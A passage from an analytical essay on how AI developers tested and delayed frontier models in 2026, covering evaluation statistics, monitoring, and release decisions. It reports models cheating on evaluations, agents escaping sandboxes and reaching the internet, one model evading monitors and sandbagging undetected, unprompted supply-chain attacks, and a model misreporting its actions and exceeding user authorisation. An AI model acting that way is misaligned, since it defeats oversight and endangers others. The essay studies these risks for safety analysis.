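| The same attack | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |

OpenAI correctly reported that Astra scored below the indicative threshold for High on the debugging test. But if that threshold is 88% or lower, it lies inside the interval around the score, so 41 tasks are too few to show that Astra would also stay below it on other bugs of the same kind.

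Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones, because attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the number of runs, $n$, to an effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts at each task, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). Suppose the earlier test, with 24 successes in 200 runs, consisted of 10 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5. The 200 runs then provide only as much information as about 36 independent runs. The interval widens from 8.2%–17.2% to about 5%–26%, so the testers can no longer rule out a rate of 20%.

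### Full marks

ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards marks for each step towards taking control of the software. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. When a model scores this high, the test provides little evidence of how much further its ability goes.

The score may also be too high. The flaws were public, so Astra could have learned about them in training, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one, and used that to break in. OpenAI then built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

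noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the newer set, compared with 100% on the public one, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, compared with 78.5%. Contamination probably explains only part of the drop. The public score combines the best of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running arbitrary code, the final step. The new flaws may also be harder. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws, which is stronger evidence of danger than its perfect score on the public set.

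Developers can replace saturated tests, but the replacements soon become saturated too. In July, Sol scored 96.7% on 63 hacking exercises that OpenAI had chosen because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. By September, OpenAI had retired the exercises. Scores on a replacement test can't be compared directly with past scores, and testers have to decide what score would be dangerous on a test that few models have taken. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", and that scores of 95% for every model could mean companies are training on the test.

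A private test can leak its answers too. In one that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model was not supposed to know that. Some interim versions of OpenAI's models inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true". With that clue, a random guess would be right 20% of the time, and the indicative threshold was 30%.

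### How to count a cheat

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide what to do with results like that:

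| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An example shows how one set of results can produce such different answers. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person 40 hours, and the model solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 40 hours. If the four cheated tasks are excluded, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly 40 hours.

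Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end. By comparison, METR had estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That was a sensible use of the available evidence, but relying on the trend means assuming there was no sudden jump in capability, which is one of the things safety tests are supposed to detect.

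Refusals create a similar problem. OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions about biology, and a refusal does not show whether the model knew the answer. For its High tests, OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts every refusal as a success:

| Astra's test | Indicative threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
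| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the test of practical know-how, which side of the threshold the model falls on depends on how refusals are scored. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%.

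OpenAI's adjustment can make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error. METR's standard rule can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating, and because breaking into the scoring system is itself a worrying skill.

### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do, is to give the model to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 beginners in a Massachusetts laboratory. They worked without guidance on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of summer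 2025.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

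The interval is so wide partly because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, raising that chance to 90% would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

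The trial is still valuable because it tests the hypothesis behind the written exams. AI models outperform experts on many biology questions, yet the participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. High scores on such questions may therefore overstate the danger from novices, at least those with little practice using AI.

The sessions ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. By the time OpenAI released Astra, the evidence was more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. A developer with a launch a few weeks away cannot run such a trial on the new model, so it can only use an older one and judge how much has changed.

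### The effort to find out

Chance can raise or lower a model's score, but too little elicitation can only lower it. Testers elicit a model's ability by improving the instructions, adding tools, allowing more time, letting several copies work together, or training it further for the task. Their best result can only stay the same or improve as they try more, so stopping early makes them more likely to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

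Astra's attack on the browser illustrates this. OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, and it first succeeded after 29 hours. Had OpenAI stopped the test after a day, it would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version. Astra needed another 12 hours to do so. Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet and saw no success against fully hardened targets.

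The method used to elicit a model's abilities can affect test results more than the version of the model does. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which this was true on some tasks, and Apollo Research's finding that models often fail without tools and succeed with better support.

The less time testers have, the more likely they are to miss a dangerous ability. As a simplified example, suppose they can try one new set-up a day, and each has an independent 15% chance of revealing a dangerous ability that the model has. The chance that they miss it after $k$ days is $0.85^k$, which is 44% after 5 days and 4% after 20. If outside testers do get days instead of weeks, as some have complained, missed abilities are the kind of error to expect.

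Repeating a test many times does not correct for a poor set-up. If a hypothetical model succeeds 12% of the time with basic instructions and would succeed 22% of the time with better ones, 800 runs with the basic instructions give a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 14%. The narrow interval may make testers more confident in a result that underestimates what the model can do.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers' rules, says that before concluding a model cannot do a task, testers should make the kind of effort that a malicious person with a full copy of the model might make. Stelling and colleagues gave one company 75% on this point for promising to match attackers' resources, but noted that it did not say what resources it assumed attackers would have. Attackers may also have months after a release to find capabilities that testers missed in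 a few weeks of testing.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), models may also recognise tests or underperform on them, which is another reason to treat a low score with caution.

### Alarms below the limit

A buffer is a gap between an alarm level and the real limit that leaves room for errors like these. METR's template describes two scores. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model at the dangerous level would score. The "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer can be confident that a model has not reached that level.

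A test meant as an early warning can use easier tasks than the threat itself involves. If an attack requires a certain skill and the model clearly lacks it, testers can rule out the attack without trying to reproduce it. This kind of test, called a rule-out evaluation, works well until the model acquires the skill. Testers then need harder tasks or must say that they cannot rule out the danger.

The buffer also has to cover whatever progress happens before anyone can respond. If scores rise by $g$ points a month, the next test is $t$ months away, safeguards take $s$ months to prepare, and measurements may be too low by $u$ points, the buffer should be at least

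$$B = g(t + s) + u.$$

If scores rise by 2 points a month, tests are 3 months apart, safeguards take 1 month to prepare and a score could be off by 5 points, the buffer should be 13 points. For a limit of 20%, the alarm should sound at 7%. If scores rise by 4 points a month, the required buffer is 21 points, which is more than the limit itself. No alarm level is then low enough, and the developer has to test more often, prepare safeguards in advance or treat every new model as past the threshold.

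METR's template calls for a new evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a model's effective training computation has grown fourfold since the last one. In 2026, models could improve a lot in six months. METR's time horizon estimate roughly quadrupled between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, about seven months apart, even under the scoring rule that gave Sol the lowest figure.

OpenAI's findings changed even faster. On 9 July it ruled out Critical cyber ability for Sol because the model had not produced a complete working attack on any of the hardened software in the test. But Sol had found promising flaws and in some cases gained partial control of the software. Under an early-warning rule, this partial success could have counted as a warning. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, less than eight weeks later, about as long as the laboratory sessions in the biology trial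 lasted.

On 3 September, OpenAI placed Astra below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In November, at most 11 weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached High, in a system card discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer gets each model's improvement all at once, so a single release can use up a buffer based on the average monthly rise.

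No one can tell how far a model is below a threshold unless someone has stated what result would cross it. In Anthropic's tests for novel biological weapons, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work they did with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic classified Mythos 5.2 as below the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, partly because none of the work had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but he asked what result would have crossed the threshold.

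### What two more weeks are worth

Better elicitation and more tasks take time, so a developer near a threshold has to decide when to stop. Suppose that a company is about to release a model and thinks there is a 4% chance that it is dangerous and the tests have missed it. Two more weeks of testing would reduce that chance to 2.5% and cost $100 million. If the expected harm from a missed danger is $H$, waiting pays when

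$$(0.04 - 0.025)\,H > \$100\text{ million}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad H > \$6.7\text{ billion}.$$

$H$ is an average over all possible outcomes, including those in which nobody exploits the danger. If one missed danger in 50 led to a catastrophe and the rest did no harm, the catastrophe would have to cost about $333 billion for waiting to be worthwhile, which is within the range OpenAI calls severe harm.

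The benefit of waiting depends heavily on how close the model is to the threshold. The 4% risk could come from a 20% chance that the model is past the threshold and a 20% chance that the tests would miss it if it were. Two more weeks of testing would reduce the chance of a miss to 12.5%. If earlier results had left only a 1% chance that the model was past the threshold, the same improvement in the tests would lower the overall risk by just 0.075 percentage points, and waiting would be worth its cost only if the potential harm exceeded about $133 billion.

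This assumes the company would act on a bad result. Returns also diminish. If another two weeks reduced the risk from 2.5% to 2% for the same price, $H$ would have to exceed $20 billion.

So far the calculation has counted all the harm, whoever suffers it. But people whose hospital or bank comes under attack may never have bought anything from the company. If the company bears only part of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, the harm has to be larger before waiting is worthwhile for the company:

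| Share of the harm that the company bears | Total harm above which waiting pays for the company |
|---|---|
| 100% | $6.7 billion |
| 50% | $13.3 billion |
| 10% | $67 billion |
| 1% | $667 billion |

Suppose a company would bear 10% of the harm from a missed danger. Two more weeks of testing would cost it $100 million and prevent an average of $300 million in harm, so waiting is clearly better for society as a whole. But the company would avoid only $30 million of its own losses, so it would release the model now, even if its estimates were honest and its arithmetic was correct.

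The cost of waiting can be different for society than for the company. If $60 million of the $100 million is profit that a rival would earn instead, society loses only $40 million, and waiting is worthwhile if the harm exceeds $2.7 billion. But waiting may also delay outsiders in finding and repairing flaws in their own software. If that delay cost them $200 million on top of the full $100 million, the total would be $300 million, and the harm would have to exceed $20 billion.

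A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so it bears the smallest share of the harm in the worst disasters.

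## What have developers done when a model came near a threshold?

When a model has come near a threshold, developers have usually released it with extra safeguards. In 2026 they also held back several models and training runs, although outsiders can seldom confirm what the developers lost by delaying.

### Two precautionary releases in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, stricter protections than any it had used before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, though it had not established that the model needed the protections. Jared Kaplan told Time that a user might be able to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

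Obsolete criticised Anthropic over the next level up, ASL-4. In 2023 the company had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3 it would define ASL-4, including "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model was getting close. When it released Opus 4, its policy contained broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not these evaluations. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. But the missing tests were a bigger problem than the broken promise, because a company can convincingly rule out a level only if it has tests that would reveal a model at that level.

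OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had expected to reach this threshold and had described its additional safeguards for biology a month earlier.

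Neither designation visibly delayed a launch. GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI had just learned that its research systems were less secure than it had thought.

### From doubt to release in 27 days

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused some RL training for two weeks. Some of Astra's training stopped too, although Astra had played no part in the attack.

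On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused some internal work on the model. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official described this as voluntary. The administration was still working out how the government might evaluate models before release.

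On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Many smaller pieces of work were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

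By then OpenAI required monitoring for Astra and whenever any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in RL training or tests. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not think it needed a similar pause, saying its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one. By the end of November, Anthropic was also delaying a training run.

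OpenAI restarted its large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. It had not yet designated Astra Critical, but was already applying its strictest security rules in case the model proved to be. It made the designation on 1 September, when the safeguards were also judged sufficient. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. Outsiders learned OpenAI's verdict two days before the launch, but the detailed test results came out only with the model, in its system card. Outsiders cannot tell how long the warning delayed the release, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date.

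### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra to attack computer systems and against Astra attacking systems without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI's main evidence of protection against misuse was that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra also refused a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered high-risk. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. More defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had measured Astra's exploit-writing ability with this special access, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could easily get from it.

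OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack systems on its own by reusing the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It placed "honeypots" in the surrounding systems, which are targets meant to tempt a model to attack them instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another evaluation, when an automatic reviewer rejected an action, Astra never tried to get around the decision.

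Those zeros are encouraging, but the true rate could still be above zero. If there were 100 honeypot tests, for example, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the same shortcut that applies to the shuttle's clean record. OpenAI also modelled the test on an incident it already knew about, so the results are better evidence about a repeat of that incident than about a new kind of misbehaviour.

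In a broader simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. This result is probably a better guide to everyday behaviour than the zero results, though it is less impressive.

### Better behaved, but harder to monitor

OpenAI relied on monitoring to catch any remaining misbehaviour. Automated systems examine Astra's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), and can stop a task if they detect something unauthorised.

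On the day of release, however, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately score badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

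A model can therefore become better behaved and still create more undetected trouble. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 2 of every 1,000 tasks and its monitors miss 10% of those cases. A newer model misbehaves only half as often, but its monitors miss 30%:

$$2 \times 0.10 = 0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 \times 0.30 = 0.3$$

The newer model produces half as much misbehaviour overall but 50% more undetected misbehaviour. No published figures show whether this happened with Astra.

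On 28 September, 25 days after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a result that seemed to conflict with OpenAI's honeypot tests. It had run a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

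The two findings may be compatible, because OpenAI counted attempts in its honeypot tests, whereas the institute's figure is for completed attacks. A more capable model will complete more attacks even if it is no more inclined to try. For example, if both models had attempted the attack in 35% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83%, the results would be

$$0.35 \times 0.18 = 6.3\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.35 \times 0.83 \approx 29\%.$$

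Customers use Astra with the classifiers switched on, so the test does not show how often the released version would do this. But the result does show that the model depends heavily on the protections around it. The classifiers would be little help if a thief copied the model's weights and ran them elsewhere.

### A margin or just an improvement?

The public evidence for Astra's safeguards mostly compares Astra with Sol. This can show that protection improved, but not that it is strong enough for a more dangerous model.

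Take the refusal rates again. The share of jailbreak requests that Astra did not refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement. But each successful jailbreak may also do more harm with Astra than with Sol. If the number of attempts stays the same and $h$ is the expected harm from one success, the risk from Astra relative to Sol is

$$\frac{0.085 \times h_{\text{Astra}}}{0.41 \times h_{\text{Sol}}}.$$

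Total risk falls only if a successful jailbreak of Astra does less than about 4.8 times as much harm as one of Sol. On OpenAI's set of recently published browser flaws, Astra's success rate was about 3.4 times Sol's. If harm per jailbreak also rose 3.4 times, total risk would fall by about 30%, but if it rose tenfold, total risk would roughly double. A tenfold rise is possible, since OpenAI defines Critical as a new kind of danger and Sol had only been High.

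This calculation leaves out the classifiers, account monitoring and limited access, any of which might stop an attacker after a refusal fails. With them, Astra's risk could be far lower than Sol's ever was. To show a margin, though, OpenAI would have to say how much remaining risk it would accept and give evidence that Astra was below that level. Its public statements show that protection against misuse improved, that Astra behaved better in OpenAI's own tests, and that Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, but not how much margin was left when OpenAI decided to release it.

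### Mythos and selected partners

Anthropic had taken longer to release Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. According to Dario Amodei, the company held it back from February to June 2026, while selected partners used a version called Claude Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic released a safer version more widely. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

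The two companies handled similar risks differently. OpenAI gave many people access to Astra but restricted its advanced cyber functions, an approach that depends on refusals and classifiers holding up against a very large number of users. Anthropic gave the early version of Mythos to few users, so it depended more on choosing them well and keeping the weights secure. A restricted release also gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool.

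Anthropic still had its other Claude models to sell, so its main loss was the one Amodei claimed, some of the time when Mythos would have been clearly ahead of its rivals.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's new security measures failed in one respect within weeks of the August restart. On 20 September a research model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It was not allowed to use the live internet, but it exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. It never identified the person.

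Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was in that category, the response took about five times as long as it should have.

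OpenAI paused RL training and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, with code and hints from researchers. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

OpenAI repaired the weaknesses. In a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that would take more effort.

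The findings also cast doubt on the earlier decision to restart. On 28 August OpenAI had judged its new safety and security requirements sufficient for its large run. It had made its research systems safer, but less than four weeks later they still had gaps that a model in training could find by itself, which left a smaller safety margin than OpenAI had thought.

OpenAI still introduced two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, during the 11-day pause, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI has described the delays to its research as costly, but it gave no figure for this one.

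### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual conference for software developers, it confirmed that it had cancelled the release.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. The new model did not always report accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything concerning safety and alignment and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

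Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* pointed out that press reports did not identify the evaluations. Without knowing the tests and the scores, outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was or how far below OpenAI's standard it fell.

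If OpenAI does refuse to release a model that behaves worse than the last one, its standards cannot fall by that measure. But as with the refusal rates, improving on the last model may not be enough.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the pauses after security incidents. Nobody had reported the model causing harm outside the company, and OpenAI cancelled because of test results that it could probably have explained away. But it may have lost little by cancelling, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and OpenAI published a system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

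### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced three separate decisions at Anthropic:

- The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which the model learns from text, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring.

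Press reports sometimes confused the training delay with the decision about public release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, whereas IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* treated the two decisions separately. Smaller research projects continued during the training delay, which Amodei said could last longer if progress on safety and security was still unsatisfactory in January.

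Anthropic delayed training to protect the model's weights against theft and to make its behaviour more reliable. Amodei described the delay as a precaution and said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and setting up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur also reported, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is hard to tell whether that number is reassuring or worrying without knowing how serious the problems were.

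The hold on general releases is closer to what capability thresholds are meant to produce. Anthropic judged that its classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, so it waited. Its safeguard margin had shrunk because the models had improved, even if the classifiers had not gotten worse.

Amodei called the delays to commercial release and internal use "costly". He also considered six weeks of training time substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

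The effect on the next model's release date could be smaller, however. Anthropic expected all the computing capacity it rents from SpaceXAI to be running in December, and more chips could shorten a training run that starts in January. Suppose a run would take 90 days on the chips available in November but only 60 on those available six weeks later. Starting 42 days late would then delay the finish by

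$$42 + 60 - 90 = 12 \text{ days}.$$

These run times are invented, and Anthropic has not said which chips it will use. A late start delays the model by the full six weeks only if nothing else would have held it up and the lost time can't be made up.

Anthropic kept releasing products that autumn, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. On the day it announced the delay, its shares were up 7% in the morning and 15.9% by the close, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even allowing for purchases by index funds, investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

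### Can anyone check a delay?

Outsiders can see that a company has not released a model, but it is much harder for them to find out when the company originally planned to release it or whether the extra time fixed the problem.

| Decision | Could outsiders see that it happened? | Could they check the original plan? | Could they check the improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos held from February to June | Yes, for general release | No | Partly, by testing the version on sale |
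| OpenAI's two-week training pause | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra's slower release | Only from OpenAI's announcements | No | Partly, by testing the released model |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause | No | Not applicable, since training was under way | Not independently |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | Yes | Only from reports of an October launch | No |
| Anthropic's training delay | No | No | Not yet |
| Anthropic's hold on releases | Partly | No | Later, by testing the released models |

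Even the size of a pause can be unclear. OpenAI first said that, for the two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, it paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. Two weeks after that statement, it wrote that it had paused "certain frontier training". CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* said the company had paused much of its model development. These descriptions could all refer to the same pause, but they give very different impressions of how much it disrupted the company's work.

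Anthropic's dates are also imprecise. A move from November to January, by at least six weeks, could be a delay of anywhere from 42 to 91 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original schedule and the delay, and that Anthropic itself decides when the work is good enough to continue.

There is some independent reason to believe that Anthropic delayed the run. In its October S-1, the company said it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining for more than a month to improve protection against theft, and Tech Trenches accepts this as evidence that the schedule changed in some way. Inventing the delay would also be risky, because many employees would know. Neither point helps an outsider judge whether the next model's weights will be secure enough in January.

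METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined some of OpenAI's protections in a pilot review and found several new weaknesses in its internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The claim that the September pause had made training safe enough to resume therefore still rested largely on OpenAI's own judgement.

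On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo, for example, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions.

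Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could significantly limit what Apollo can report about delays, because the employees who planned a launch may be the best source for its original date. Apollo's assignment is to examine whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting safeguards, whether models have tried to subvert them, and whether monitors would notice. It does not include checking how long a pause lasted or what OpenAI gave up by pausing.

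## Which measures could protect a safety margin from a deadline?

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI delayed models in 2026 at their own discretion. By December both companies had proposed rules that would leave less to an executive's judgement just before a deadline. A company can adopt some of these rules alone, but other rules would work only if its competitors adopted them too.

### Waiting even after the tests are done

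In February 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion when its safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that Amodei told them to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, a delay Amodei described as painful.

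The conclusion may well have been right. But the delay would end as soon as the team was satisfied, so each extra day of testing postponed the launch. With a fixed waiting period, testing during that period doesn't postpone the launch, so a company gains nothing by finishing early.

Take the earlier example of a model with a 20% chance of being past a threshold. Each day of testing has a 15% chance of revealing the danger if it exists, and missing it would cost the company $1 billion. The first day of testing is worth

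$$0.20 \times 0.15 \times \$1\text{ billion} = \$30\text{ million}$$

to the company, and each later day is worth 15% less than the day before. Running the tests costs $1 million a day, and postponing the launch costs another $7 million a day. A company that can launch whenever it likes stops when a day of testing is worth less than $8 million. During a compulsory wait, it stops only when a day is worth less than $1 million.

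| Rule | Days of testing | Chance of missing a danger that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Launch when satisfied | 9 | 23% |
| Wait at least 14 days | 14 | 10% |
| Wait at least 60 days | 21 | 3% |

Under the 60-day rule, the company runs out of worthwhile tests after three weeks. It could still use the remaining time for slower work that the example leaves out, such as laboratory studies.

A waiting period before release gives teams time to look for dangers, but finding one would still delay the release as much as before. If a bad result on day 12 would mean another month of repairs, a manager judged on this quarter's sales may prefer not to look very hard, so someone else needs to run at least some of the tests. Rasmussen warned that people come to rely on wide margins in general. Teams may likewise come to rely on the wait and put off tests that they used to run during training.

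### Anthropic's 14 days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA* explains that staff can use the model for safety tests and alignment work (making models behave as their developers intend) once Anthropic considers internal use safe. The rule does not prevent a release during those two weeks, so it mainly relieves pressure from researchers who want to use the new model.

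The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. METR's November findings suggest that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Without a wait, a new model could influence its successor before anyone had finished testing it.

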